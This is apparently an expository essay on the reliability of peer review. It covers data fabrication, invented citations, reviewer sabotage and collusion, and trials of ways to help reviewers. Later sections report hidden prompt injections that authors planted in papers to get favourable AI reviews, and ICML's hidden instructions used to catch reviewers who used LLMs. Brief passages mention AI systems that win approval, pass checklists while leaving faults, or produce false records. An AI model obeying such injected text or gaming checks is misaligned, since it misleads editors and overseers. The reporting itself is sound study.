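The spreadsheets were no use without someone able and willing to study them. Carlisle told Ioannidis that he spent about three hours on each one, longer than many reviewers spend on a whole paper, and one took him more than 24 hours. Even so, he edited one trial through several revisions before noticing that columns of its data repeated themselves. The authors then explained that a medical student had made the data up. Three other trials, all by the same authors, shared some patients whose ages, heights or weights differed between trials. Carlisle noticed this only when he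 looked at the three spreadsheets together while writing his paper.

Ioannidis thinks that Carlisle caught only the obvious cases, and that a clean spreadsheet does not show that a trial is honest. The spreadsheet is a final version, which people may have altered many times since the first measurement, and reviewers cannot tell from it whether the staff assigned patients at random. Reviewers who have the data can check whether the paper matches them, but must still ask whether the data match what happened.

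Asking authors for their data may improve papers even before anyone examines the data. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2025), a later project at the same journal, followed 68 trials whose authors were asked for patient data during review. Authors supplied the data for 59 trials (87%), although most of the manuscripts did not mention making data available. For six trials, the authors then reported errors of their own that they wanted to correct, with no other prompting. One group withdrew its paper without sending anything. Bramley suggests that authors check their work when they expect someone else to check it. The study had no comparison group, so some authors might have found the mistakes anyway.

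Sometimes even a paper's authors lack access to its data, and their names then give readers no assurance about it. In 2020 researchers retracted two prominent papers on COVID-19 because all but one of the authors had been unable to see the patient data, which the company Surgisphere held and called confidential.

These results are a reason to keep records of how an AI system produced its answer. A developer can store every command an AI agent runs and every file it creates, which is more than most editors can demand of an author. The records would help most against careless fabrication, such as a reported experiment that the agent never ran. They would help less if the system could produce false records, and a person or another AI system would still have to read them.

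### References to papers that do not exist

By contrast, reviewers can catch invented references without specialist knowledge or private data. Language models sometimes cite papers that do not exist, and anyone can look up a title in a few seconds.

The organisers of the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language technology, found such references in more than 100 papers that they had already accepted. According to ACL's statement, an automated tool flagged possible cases during final checks, and senior organisers confirmed each one by hand and then rejected the papers. Reviewers had spotted many invented references earlier, which led to other rejections, but they missed many others.

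NeurIPS had a similar problem in 2025, even though it had told reviewers to look out for invented references. GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, reported at least 100 of them in accepted papers. *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* (The Decoder) lists 51 affected papers out of 4,841 examined, and *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) lists at least 53, which is about 1% in both cases. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) reports that each affected paper had three to five reviewers.

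The problem grew quickly. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) searched all the papers published at three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one invented reference. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 were invented. Journals and preprint sites had removed only a fraction of them.

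Conferences disagree about how much an invented reference discredits the rest of a paper. In a statement that Goldman quotes, the NeurIPS board said that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. An author might have given a language model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. ACL, by contrast, argues that a made-up citation damages the integrity of the whole document, whoever or whatever wrote it. ICLR, another large machine learning conference, treats invented references as a violation of its code of ethics and rejects papers that contain them.

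The board is probably right that many of these papers report real research, but an invented reference is good evidence that no author checked that part of the paper. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that publication relies on authors to check their work first and on reviewers to check it again. They argue that if authors skip the first check, no amount of reviewing can replace it.

Invented references may also be one of the easier problems to solve, since software can search for every title before a paper reaches a reviewer. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (November 2026) carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". But if invented references disappear, editors will lose a convenient sign that nobody checked a paper, and unchecked claims in its main text could remain.

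NeurIPS ran detection software on the 2026 submissions to its track for evaluations and datasets, and the share rated at least 90% AI-written had increased more than tenfold in a year. These ratings concern only the writing, and a paper written by AI may be correct. Gusev and Bernal Neira, for example, found no major scientific error in the part of their agents' work that they checked. So reviewers who accept an AI-written paper submitted as a test have not necessarily failed. To learn whether they missed anything, the experimenter would need to know what was wrong with the paper, as in the trials with planted errors.

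### Why nobody knows the detection rate for fraud

Researchers can count only the frauds that someone has caught, because an undetected fraud looks like an honest paper. The detection rate on a list of known frauds is therefore 100% by construction.

Comparing the fabricated papers found by two investigators can give an estimate of the total in a collection, but only if the investigators' errors are independent. Suppose the first finds 40 and the second finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The second has found half of the first's cases. If the second also found half of all the fabricated papers, there are 60 in total. But if the collection held another 200 fabrications too well made for either investigator to notice, the two lists would be the same, and the second investigator's true detection rate would be 30 out of 260, or about 12%.

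Estimates of the total therefore depend on their assumptions. Ioannidis applied the rates of false data at *Anaesthesia* to all registered trials from the seven countries and estimated that almost 90,000 were false. After allowing for unregistered trials, he suggested 200,000 to 300,000. He acknowledges the uncertainty, which is very large. The rate for Egypt comes from seven trials and the rate for Iran from four, all submitted to one journal in one speciality.

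The number of retractions does not measure fraud either. *Keep calm and carry on* notes that retractions for fraud have increased dramatically, but that this could mean more fraud or better policing. Similarly, a country or field may have many retractions because its researchers are dishonest or because its editors investigate. The count also depends heavily on whom people already suspect, because once a journal retracts a paper or two by an author, people examine the author's other work. Carlisle says a flurry of retractions tends to follow.

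Not every retraction involves dishonesty. The reasons Carlisle lists for retractions of work on COVID-19 include wrong test results and disagreement among the authors. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted PREDIMED, a trial of the Mediterranean diet, after his method showed that the starting measurements were extremely unlikely for a properly randomised trial. The journal replaced the paper with a corrected analysis. Carlisle describes PREDIMED as the only case of false data he had previously detected that did not result from deceit.

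Many false papers are never retracted. About a third of the trials in which Carlisle found false data were later published, mostly in other journals. Authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere, and confidentiality prevents editors from warning each other. *Anaesthesia* itself published one trial that Carlisle later identified as a zombie. More than a year after asking the authors' institution to investigate, the journal was still waiting for a result and had published only a statement of concern.

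A journal could establish a minimum rate of false data by demanding the raw data for a random sample of submissions and examining all of it. *Anaesthesia* chose trials because they seemed suspicious, came from particular countries or had been provisionally accepted, so its figures do not give a reliable minimum for trials in general. A random audit would still miss false data that its investigators could not recognise, but its result would not depend on whom they already distrusted.

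## Strategic behaviour by reviewers and authors

Reviewers can also give a wrong verdict on purpose. At large machine learning conferences, many reviewers have their own papers under review, so they can gain by judging competing papers wrongly. This overlap exists partly because organisers require authors to help with reviewing. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues told authors that they must nominate a qualified reviewer with each paper, and that anyone submitting four or more papers must help run the review process.

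### Marking down a rival

Suppose four people submit papers A, B, C and D to a workshop. Each author scores the other three papers from 0 to 10, and the workshop accepts the two with the highest average scores. All four authors have the same private opinion of what score each paper deserves.

| | A | B | C | D | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone scores honestly | 9 | 7 | 6 | 5 | A and B |
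| C's author gives B a 3 | 9 | 5.7 | 6 | 5 | A and C |
| The authors of B and C give each other 0 | 9 | 4.7 | 4 | 5 | A and D |

One dishonest score gets C in. If B's author expects this and retaliates, both lose, and the weakest paper takes the second place.

Outside science, people do evaluate their peers strategically. *Manipulation and peer mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2024) surveys contests in which the competitors also choose the winner. In one company, employees gave lower grades to colleagues who were eligible for the same promotion and tended to inflate the grades of those who were not. Entrepreneurs in India reported much less accurately on each other when their reports could influence who received a business grant, and favoured friends and family.

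Reviewers have less to gain from unfairly rejecting a rival's work when many submissions are competing. NeurIPS accepted about 5,300 papers in 2025, so a reviewer acting alone would have gained almost nothing by getting a rival paper rejected, because thousands of other papers could have taken its place. The gain is larger on a small funding panel, or when two groups are racing to publish the same result.

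### The art exhibition game

Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, varied the level of competition in a laboratory experiment to test its effect. One of the researchers describes the design in The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*. The 144 participants drew images on a computer and submitted them to one of several exhibitions. In each round they also reviewed three images by other participants, on a scale from 0 to 10, without knowing who had drawn them. Images with high scores went on display and earned their authors money.

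In one condition, every displayed image earned a fixed sum. In the competitive condition, the successful authors split the reward, so each additional image on display reduced each author's share.

When reviewers were competing, many gave lower scores to images submitted to the same exhibition as their own. When rewards were fixed, they scored the images of direct rivals and other participants about the same. This comparison is convincing evidence of strategic scoring because a reviewer who was just harsh would have given everyone low scores.

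Competition also reduced agreement between reviewers. An independent group of 620 people online gave the images 23,627 ratings. Reviewers in the competitive condition rejected more images, but the displayed images were not rated higher on average, because these reviewers also rejected more of the good ones. Competition did have the benefit of making the images more varied and innovative.

The game probably makes sabotage easier than in science. A drawing has no errors to find, so a reviewer could give it a 2 without inventing a fault, whereas a scientific reviewer has to write down reasons that an editor may check. Another experiment in Olckers and Walsh's survey suggests that reviewers prefer to distort the claims that are harder to check. Participants prepared letters for posting, then counted each other's letters and rated the quality of the work. When a bonus depended on these reports,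 they undercounted a little but sabotaged each other more by lowering the quality ratings. Similarly, strategic reviewers of a paper would probably attack its significance more than its proofs.

Cooperation between authors and reviewers can make reviews more accurate, as it did in the game described in *Cooperation between Referees and Authors Increases Peer Review Accuracy*. Players solved exam-style problems or accepted and rejected each other's solutions. The problems had right answers, which left reviewers less room for self-serving judgements.

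### A test for strategic rankings

A careful saboteur can lower strong papers and raise weak ones while keeping a normal average score, so organisers who look for reviewers with unusually low scores might miss them. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020), in *Catch Me if I Can*, therefore designed a test for sabotage in contests where reviewers rank papers, which means every reviewer gives the same number of first and last places.

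The test measures how much each reviewer's ranking helped that reviewer's own paper. For reviewers with one paper each, the statistic is

τ = Σ*ᵢ* (*i*'s final position given *i*'s actual ranking − *i*'s average final position if *i* had ranked at random)

First place is position 1, so a negative τ means that reviewers' rankings tended to help their own papers. Some honest rankings will do so by chance, so the test recalculates τ many times with the authors shuffled, as if each reviewer had written somebody else's paper. If the real τ is lower than about 95% of the shuffled values, the test detects strategic behaviour. When everyone is honest, it gives a false positive at most 5% of the time.

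To see how people manipulate rankings, the researchers recruited 55 students from an AI course at Carnegie Mellon University. Each student played as one of 20 players, whose "papers" had values from 1 to 20. Students saw the values of their own paper and four others, then ranked those four. The researchers told them to manipulate their rankings to improve their own position. In the first four rounds the other players were bots that ranked honestly, and in the fifth they were other students.

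At first, half of the students who manipulated reversed the true order, which gains nothing on average. By the fourth round, 96% put their closest competitors at the bottom.

The researchers then applied the test to random groups of 20 students. The table shows how often the test reported manipulation (its power). One version also used trusted rankings from an impartial source, in this case the true order.

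| Round | Power with trusted rankings | Power without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 17% |
| 2 | 57% | 2% |
| 3 | 87% | 16% |
| 4 | 100% | 1% |
| 5 | 9% | 8% |

The results in the right-hand column are very poor, considering that nearly every student was manipulating in every round. A test that ignored the data and raised an alarm at random 5% of the time would have done better in rounds 2 and 4. Without trusted rankings, the test has to use the other students' rankings, which were also manipulated, to determine whether a manipulation succeeded. The weak result with trusted rankings in round 5 seems to have been bad luck in who ranked whom, since the test with trusted rankings had useful power in simulations of the same round with other assignments.

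So the test works well mainly when somebody already has a good idea of the right answer. In a classroom, an instructor can provide this by grading the homework too, and in simulations the test still worked when the trusted rankings contained a fair amount of error. A conference has no trusted ranking to compare against. The 5% limit on false alarms also holds only if reviewers' honest mistakes are unrelated to their own papers. A scientist who sincerely believes in one method may both use it and mark down papers that use competing methods, and the test could wrongly flag that as strategic.

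Stelmakh and colleagues designed the test to detect manipulation in a group as a whole, so it cannot be used to show that a particular person manipulated. It also misses failed attempts at manipulation, such as reversing the order of a ranking.

### Rules that remove the incentive

Organisers can instead make sabotage pointless by splitting participants into two halves, having each half review only the other's papers, and choosing winners separately within each half. No participant's reviews can then affect their own result.

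Splitting the papers can make the selection less accurate. In the example with four papers, if A and B fall in one half and C and D in the other, and each half has one place, then A and C get in although B is better than C. A random split puts the two best papers in the same half one time in three.

This drawback nearly disappears at a large conference. Suppose 20,000 papers compete for 5,000 places, and the papers are split randomly into two halves with 2,500 places each. On average, only about 24 of the best 5,000 papers would lose their places because too many good papers fell in one half. That effect is far smaller than the disagreement between the two NeurIPS committees.

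Loss of expertise is a bigger problem. A random split rules out about half of the people qualified to review any given paper, which matters most for new topics with few experts. Co-authors must also be in the same half, as must their other co-authors, and these chains can link much of a field together. Initial tests suggest that workable splits exist at real conferences and that the loss of expertise may be moderate.

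Choosing a single winner is much harder. Olckers and Walsh describe results for contests in which people nominate each other and the ideal winner is the person with the most nominations. If a rule involves no chance and nobody can affect their own result, it may have to pick someone with no nominations. The random split does better, because the winner has on average at least a quarter as many nominations as the most popular candidate. That candidate has a one-half chance of being in the half the winner comes from, and their nominations count only if they come from the other half, which each does half the time.

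If people's votes must not affect their own chances of winning, no rule can guarantee that the winner has, on average, more than half as many nominations as the leading candidate. Suppose two people nominate each other. At least one of them, say Ana, wins with probability at most one half. If Ana withdraws her nomination, she is the only person nominated, but her chance of winning must stay the same, so she still wins at most half the time. This is a worst case, and when the leading candidate has many nominations, rules can come close to matching that number on average.

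Stelmakh and colleagues cite evidence of another drawback, which is that reviewers put in less effort under such rules. This may be because rules that remove the reason to cheat also remove a reason to read carefully.

### Collusion

Splitting the participants doesn't stop two people in different halves from agreeing to praise each other's papers. Olckers and Walsh think preventing every form of collusion is probably impossible, and they cite a proof that no rule for choosing a fixed number of winners can both resist collusion by groups and perform well.

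At a large conference, an author gains little from sabotaging a rival, because one rejection barely changes the author's own chances. Collusion still helps, because a friendly reviewer writes one of the three or four reviews of the author's paper.

Nobody knows how common collusion in peer review is. Xing and Brian (2026), in *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, report that strangers openly recruit partners on social media before every submission deadline. These posts show that people try to collude, but not how many succeed. Xing and Brian argue that such deals survive because conferences recur every few months and people remember who kept their word. Without that repetition, the deals should in theory collapse, since a colluder who praises a partner's paper takes a risk and gets nothing for it at the time.

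In a simulated conference, the best detector of collusion had an F1 score of 0.32. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector catches most colluders and accuses few innocent people. Collusion pushed out 70 honest papers but hardly changed the average quality of accepted papers, so an organiser who monitored only that average would not notice it. These figures depend on assumptions about how colluders behave.

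Researchers who build collusion detectors, like those who study fraud, don't know which cases went undetected. In *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026) remove a suspected group's reviews and check whether the group's own papers then do worse than expected. They tested this on data from ICLR's 2021 conference, but had to add the collusion themselves and guess who had reviewed what, because the reviewers were anonymous. The method also needs most reviewers to be honest, because it compares suspects with everyone else.

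Conferences can partly randomise the assignment of reviewers, so that nobody can count on getting a particular paper. Xing and Brian estimate that this lowers the quality of the match between reviewers and papers by 5 to 15%. In 2026, ICML's organisers also warned that they might reject every paper by anyone who co-wrote an offending paper, even if that person knew nothing of the offence. This policy gives the heads of research groups a strong reason to supervise their colleagues, but it can punish innocent people.

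### Authors who play the odds or target AI reviewers

Authors can exploit the randomness of review without a reviewer's help by splitting their work into several similar papers. If each borderline paper has a 25% chance of acceptance and the verdicts are independent, an author who submits four has a 68% chance of getting at least one accepted. ICML's organisers call these papers "thinly sliced contributions" and say that generative AI has made them more common. Since 2026, ICML has required authors to cite and discuss their other related submissions to the conference as they would earlier work.

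Other authors have tried to influence reviewers who use AI. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported 17 preprints containing hidden instructions that asked AI tools for favourable reviews. *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments* (Crouse, 2025) says the papers came from 14 institutions in eight countries. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 such preprints. These are minimum counts, because they include only public papers in which somebody found the instructions.

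ICML had forbidden its 2025 reviewers to write reviews with AI, so instructions to AI hidden in submitted papers should have had no effect. The organisers still called hiding them misconduct and compared it to offering a bribe to a reviewer who is not supposed to take one, in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025).

### How ICML enforced its rules in 2026

In 2026 ICML itself used hidden instructions to catch reviewers who broke its rules on language models. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the conference's two policies. One banned reviewers from using language models at all, and the other allowed them to use the models to understand papers and polish their reviews. Reviewers stated their preferences, and the organisers applied the ban only to people who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

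The organisers added text to every submitted PDF that a human reader would not normally see, with instructions for a language model to include two specific phrases in its review. They chose the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by accident. Staff then checked every flagged review by hand. The organisers put the chance of even one false accusation at 0.0001.

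The organisers found 795 reviews, by 506 reviewers, that broke the ban, and they deleted those reviews. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the 398 people nominated to review in return for those submissions had broken the ban. They completely removed the 51 reviewers who had broken it in more than half of their reviews.

The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews at the conference, including those written under the permissive policy, so the rate among reviewers who had agreed to the ban must have been higher. The check was easy to get around and became public knowledge early in the review period. Agarwal and colleagues say it may have caught only the most careless cases, in which someone gave the PDF to a model and pasted in its answer.

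The organisers said they were not judging the reviewers' intentions or the quality of their reviews. Most of the reviewers were probably trying to save time, not damage a rival. But they broke a rule they had agreed to, which suggests that organisers cannot rely on promises alone when breaking them saves hours of work.

The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that NeurIPS adopted a similar check in 2026 and that some researchers objected to being treated as suspects. One reviewer converted a paper to another format, saw the hidden text, and initially rejected the paper because of it. Such checks can therefore hurt authors who have done nothing wrong.

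### Distortion without intent

Sabotage, collusion and hidden instructions all require someone to try to mislead. But rewarding approval can distort research even if everyone is honest.

Selection alone can make papers more appealing to reviewers, even if no author tries to please them. Suppose a paper's score is the sum of its quality and its appeal to reviewers, and that the two are unrelated and vary equally. If a conference accepts the top quarter of papers by score, the accepted papers will average about 0.9 standard deviations above the mean in both quality and appeal. If students then learn to write by copying accepted papers, the next year's submissions will be more appealing, whether or not they are better.

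Authors may also knowingly adapt to reviewers without deceiving them. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* argues that reviewers tend to support papers that share their working assumptions. A researcher who needs publications therefore has good reason to choose safe assumptions over ones that might lead to a larger discovery or to nothing. The resulting papers can all be correct while the field as a whole explores too little.

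AI reviewers can also reward appeal. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes experiments in which AI reviewers gave papers higher scores when only the presentation changed. The researchers were trying to raise the scores, but an author who revised in good faith after each round of AI feedback, or an AI system trained to win approval, could also raise them without improving the evidence.

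Scores often cannot show whether anyone meant to mislead. A reviewer who gives a rival's paper a 3 may be protecting their own career or may have found a real flaw. Penalties can deter people from knowingly breaking rules, but they do not reduce distortion that involves no rule-breaking.

*On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* suggests adding prediction competitions, in which researchers succeed by forecasting results correctly. Their forecasts are checked against the actual results, whereas in the art exhibition game competition made reviews less fair because rivals did the judging.

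## Trials of ways to help reviewers

Penalties may stop some reviewers from cheating, but they don't help honest reviewers notice a paper's flaws. Journals and conferences have tried to help them with training, checklists, statisticians, group discussion and, more recently, comments from AI. Few trials of these methods counted the errors that reviewers found. Most relied on ratings of the reviews or the finished papers, so their results depend on the raters' judgment.

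### Training

The 607 BMJ reviewers who searched for planted errors were taking part in a trial of training. Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned them to three groups. One group attended a full-day workshop on what editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial. Another received a package based on the same materials to work through at home, and a control group received no training. Everyone reviewed one test paper beforehand. Those who stayed in the trial reviewed a second two or three months after the training and a third some months later. The table shows how many of the nine major errors they found on average.

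| | Control group | Workshop | Home package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Third paper | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

On the second paper, trained reviewers found 40 to 50% more errors than the control group, but they still missed about two-thirds of the errors in the paper. On the third paper, their lead over the control group shrank to an average of about half an error for those trained by workshop and two-thirds of an error for those trained with the package. The lead was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for reviewers' first results and for the number of comparisons.

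Some of the benefit probably remained, although Schroter and colleagues concluded that it had disappeared. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), from an organisation that reviews medical evidence, appears to combine the two trained groups' results on the third paper. It gives 3.25 errors for trained reviewers and 2.7 for the others, with a confidence interval for the difference of 0.20 to 0.90. Trained reviewers found slightly more errors in the third paper than in the second, so they had not obviously forgotten what they learned, but the control group improved by more. Untrained reviewers may have learned from practice, or the third paper's errors may have been easier to find.

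A gain of this size would help an editor little. It would raise the detection rate from 30% to about 36%. In the earlier example, if training did not change the false alarm rate, the risk of a serious flaw after one clean review would fall from 16.3% to about 15.1%.

Training had a larger effect on verdicts. On the second paper, 92% of reviewers who received the package and 84% of those who attended the workshop recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the control group. On the third paper, 91% of the package group recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the control group. Rejection was the right answer for papers this bad, so these reviewers made better recommendations. But because the trial included no sound papers, the results can't show whether training improved reviewers' judgment or only made them harsher.

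Reviewers' own opinions were a poor guide to how much the training helped. About four in five in each trained group expected their reviews to improve. On a five-point quality scale, editors rated the package group's reviews of the second paper only 0.29 points higher than the control group's, less than the 0.4 that the researchers had decided in advance would matter to a journal. By the third paper, the groups did not differ significantly.

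Other forms of training did no better. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled the BMJ trial with tests of workshops, mentoring and feedback from editors at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Across 616 reviewers, training did not improve the rated quality of reviews, although results varied widely between trials.

Houry, Green and Callaham (2012) tested mentoring by pairing new reviewers with senior ones, who discussed each of the new reviewers' first three reviews with them. According to *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, the 24 mentored reviewers who finished the trial averaged 3.5 out of 5 on those reviews, and the 22 in the control group averaged 3.4. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit. Still, the result makes it more likely that the novices who did well at ICML in 2020 owed their success to the selection test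 they had passed rather than to the mentoring.

All this training was brief. A day's course can remind a doctor to check how a study assigned patients to treatments, but it is too short to teach a subject. These trials therefore provide little evidence on whether longer study would make up for a reviewer's lack of knowledge.

### Narrow checks for inexperienced reviewers

An editor can ask reviewers a series of small questions instead of teaching them to judge a whole paper. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*. The participants were 119 students, junior doctors and other early-career researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial. Each completed a short training module and then assessed one manuscript with an online tool.

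The tool covered nine points. Eight came from CONSORT, a widely used guideline for reporting randomised trials, and included how the researchers assigned patients and whether they reported harms. Each point had yes-or-no questions about whether the manuscript gave specific details. If any detail was missing, the tool marked that point as incomplete.

The ninth point was whether the authors had switched the trial's primary outcome, the main result it was designed to measure. Researchers should enter this outcome in a public register. If they later report a different one, they may have picked whichever result looked best. The novices checked for a switch by comparing the manuscript with the register.

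Chauvin and colleagues compared the novices' answers with the reports that the journals' usual reviewers had written on the same manuscripts. Two experienced researchers assessed each manuscript to establish the right answers. For switched outcomes, the novices wrongly flagged 23% of sound items and the usual reviewers wrongly flagged 2% (specificities of 77% and 98%).

| | Novices with the tool | Journals' usual reviewers |
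|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reporting: detection rate | 86% | 20% |
| Incomplete reporting: false alarm rate | 39% | 23% |
| Switched primary outcome: detection rate | 61% | 11% |
| Switched primary outcome: false alarm rate | 23% | 2% |

The novices caught 22 of the 36 manuscripts with a switched outcome, while the usual reviewers caught 4, even though each novice worked alone and the journals had used about 2.5 reviewers per manuscript. The novices also raised 19 false alarms among the other 83 manuscripts, so only about half of their alarms were correct. An editor could accept this error rate, since anyone can confirm a switch by checking the register.

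The usual reviewers did poorly at identifying incomplete reporting. They complained about 20% of the incomplete items and 23% of the complete ones, so an editor could not have told from their complaints which items were incomplete. The trials with planted errors did not show whether reviewers also object to sound work, but on this narrow task they objected to it about as often as to flawed work. Of the nine points in each manuscript, the usual reviewers judged an average of 5.03 correctly and the novices 6.39. A report with no objections would have scored 5.46.

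That comparison is a little unfair to the usual reviewers. Nobody had asked them to check these nine points, and the two experts counted an omission only if it would seriously hinder someone trying to combine the trial with others. A reviewer's request for some other useful detail could therefore have counted as a false alarm.

Chauvin and colleagues also did not assign reviewers to the two methods at random, and their study can't show which part of the novices' treatment helped. The novices had a tool, special training and a single task, and they knew they were in a study. Senior reviewers with the same tool might have done as well or better.

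### What a checklist passes over

A list of narrow questions can help a less expert reviewer because whoever wrote it has already done the hardest part, deciding what to look for. For example, suppose a heart trial was registered to count deaths within a year, but the paper's main result is hospital visits within six months. A reader can see the difference without knowing any cardiology. The list also prevents reviewers from stopping after two or three faults, and somebody else can easily check a specific answer.

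Reviewers apparently have to answer the questions one by one. Cochrane reports that when journals only emailed reviewers reminders to check items on a reporting checklist, the share of items that papers reported adequately rose by two percentage points, and the true effect could be zero. The trials measured the papers, not what reviewers noticed, so the rise may be small partly because authors ignored some of the advice.

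The tool worked best on questions that required little interpretation. For trial registration, the novices caught 89% of omissions and wrongly flagged 5% of sound manuscripts. For harms, they caught 97% of omissions but also flagged 92% of the manuscripts that had reported harms adequately, so an objection on that point was almost no evidence of an omission.

Part of the trouble may be the rule that a single missing detail makes a point incomplete. If a point has five details and a novice has an independent 10% chance of wrongly marking each one as missing, the chance of wrongly calling the point incomplete is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Breaking a question into smaller parts makes each part easier but gives the reviewer more chances to be wrong, so it matters how the tool combines the answers.

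Some questions take expertise to answer, even when they are short and printed on a form. *Structured peer review* describes a pilot at 23 Elsevier journals that gave all reviewers the same set of questions. Across 107 manuscripts, reviewers agreed most often about the paper's flow and structure, 72% of the time. They agreed only 53% of the time on whether the data supported the conclusions, and 52% on whether the statistics were appropriate and well described.

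A checklist also misses problems that its questions don't cover. A reviewer using the CONSORT items in Chauvin's tool checks whether a paper reports its methods, not whether the methods are good. If researchers assigned patients by the day of the week and described this fully, a novice could mark the description complete even though the assignment was not random. Invented data would pass as well. If a paper uses a new method, perhaps nobody knows yet which questions to ask about it.

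An AI developer could use checklists in much the same way, by having people with modest expertise confirm many small facts about an AI system's work. Someone who understands the whole task would still have to write the list and judge whether the facts together support the conclusion. Training an AI system to pass the checks could also teach it to satisfy each item while leaving faults that no item covers.

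### Adding a statistician

An editor can also recruit a reviewer with expertise the others lack. At the Spanish medical journal *Medicina Clínica*, Cobo and colleagues (2007) randomly assigned manuscripts to receive an extra review by a statistician, a check against reporting guidelines, both or neither. Arnau and colleagues (2003) had already tested extra statistical reviews there. Together, the two trials had 105 usable manuscripts for testing the effect of adding a statistical review.

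*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* found that adding a statistician to the reviewers raised the quality of the revised papers by 0.58 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.19 to 0.98). If quality follows a bell curve, the average paper with a statistical review was better than about 72% of papers without one. Guideline checks raised quality by 0.19 standard deviations across two trials, but the confidence interval (−0.22 to 0.61) includes zero. The two intervals overlap, so we can't be sure that statisticians helped more than guideline checks did.

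This is the most encouraging result from a randomised trial in this group. It makes sense, because a statistician should be less likely than another medical reviewer to make the same mistakes as the existing medical reviewers.

The evidence is thin, however. One team ran both trials at one journal, and the earlier trial lost nearly half its manuscripts before the analysis. An extra review by a doctor instead of a statistician might have helped too. The 34-item quality scale measures whether authors describe their research clearly and in enough detail for readers to judge it, not whether the research is correct. A statistician could raise a paper's score by getting the authors to explain a bad analysis properly.

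Adding a specialist also requires an editor to know which speciality is missing. That is easy for a clinical trial, which always needs statistics, but much harder for work in a new field.

### Discussion and agreement

If reviewers know different things, talking to each other should help them combine their knowledge. One test is to have separate groups discuss the same submission. If discussion leads each group towards the right answer, the groups' judgments should move closer together.

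Discussion generally doesn't bring separate groups of reviewers into agreement. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023) cites four earlier studies in which discussion increased agreement within groups but did not increase agreement between groups, and often reduced it. One is the NIH work, in which panels reached a consensus that other panels did not share. In another, as Stelmakh and colleagues describe it, Hofer and colleagues (2000) had pairs of reviewers judge the quality of medical care. Discussion brought the two members of a pair closer together but did not bring different pairs closer to each other.

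Discussion sometimes changes little because reviewers already agree. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a European Union grant scheme, found that reviewers' independent scores agreed well with each other and with the score they settled on after meeting.

Stelmakh and colleagues tested whether reviewers follow whoever speaks first, one possible cause of false consensus. They ran the experiment at ICML in 2020 on 1,544 borderline papers whose reviewers disagreed. For a random half of the papers, the organisers asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and then asked the least favourable one to join in. For the other half, they reversed the order. Asking both reviewers kept the mix of participants about the same, so the two halves differed mainly in who began. Reviewers and area chairs did not know about the experiment.

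The requests worked. The most favourable reviewer opened 53% of discussions in the first half and 9% in the second. The reviewers who opened discussions had initially scored the papers 4.03 out of 6 on average in the first half and 2.76 in the second.

The conference accepted 21% of papers when a supporter was asked to speak first and 25% when a critic was. Herding would have produced the opposite difference, and this one could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval also makes it unlikely that a favourable opening raised the acceptance rate by more than about one percentage point.

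During the discussion period, reviewers moved towards the average of their original scores. Those who had opened the discussion moved towards the others, who moved slightly towards them, so a paper's mean score changed by only 0.01 points while the spread narrowed. Suppose one reviewer has found a broken proof and scores the paper 2 out of 10, while two others score it 8. If they compromise on 4, 7 and 7, the average is still 6. The proof is still broken, but the chair may now be less likely to notice that one reviewer had a serious objection.

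These studies do not settle whether discussion is useful. Every paper in the ICML experiment was open to discussion, so there was no comparison with decisions made without it. None of the studies had an independent measure of which verdicts were right. A conference could get closer to an answer by planting an error that only one reviewer in a group is likely to recognise, then counting how often the others accept that reviewer's objection after discussion. If they accepted mistaken objections just as often, discussion would be making reviewers more confident without helping them tell which objections are right.

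### AI comments on human reviews

The largest randomised trial of help for reviewers took place at ICLR in 2025. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025) built a system that read each selected review alongside the paper and suggested improvements to the review about an hour after the reviewer submitted it. The system looked for vague comments, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks, but it did not review the paper or propose new criticisms.

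The system used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model far less capable than current ones. Two copies drafted suggestions separately, a third merged them, a fourth removed inaccurate or petty ones, and a fifth formatted the result. Automated tests then blocked suggestions that were unconstructive or only repeated what the reviewer had written. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the suggestions, and reviewers could ignore them.

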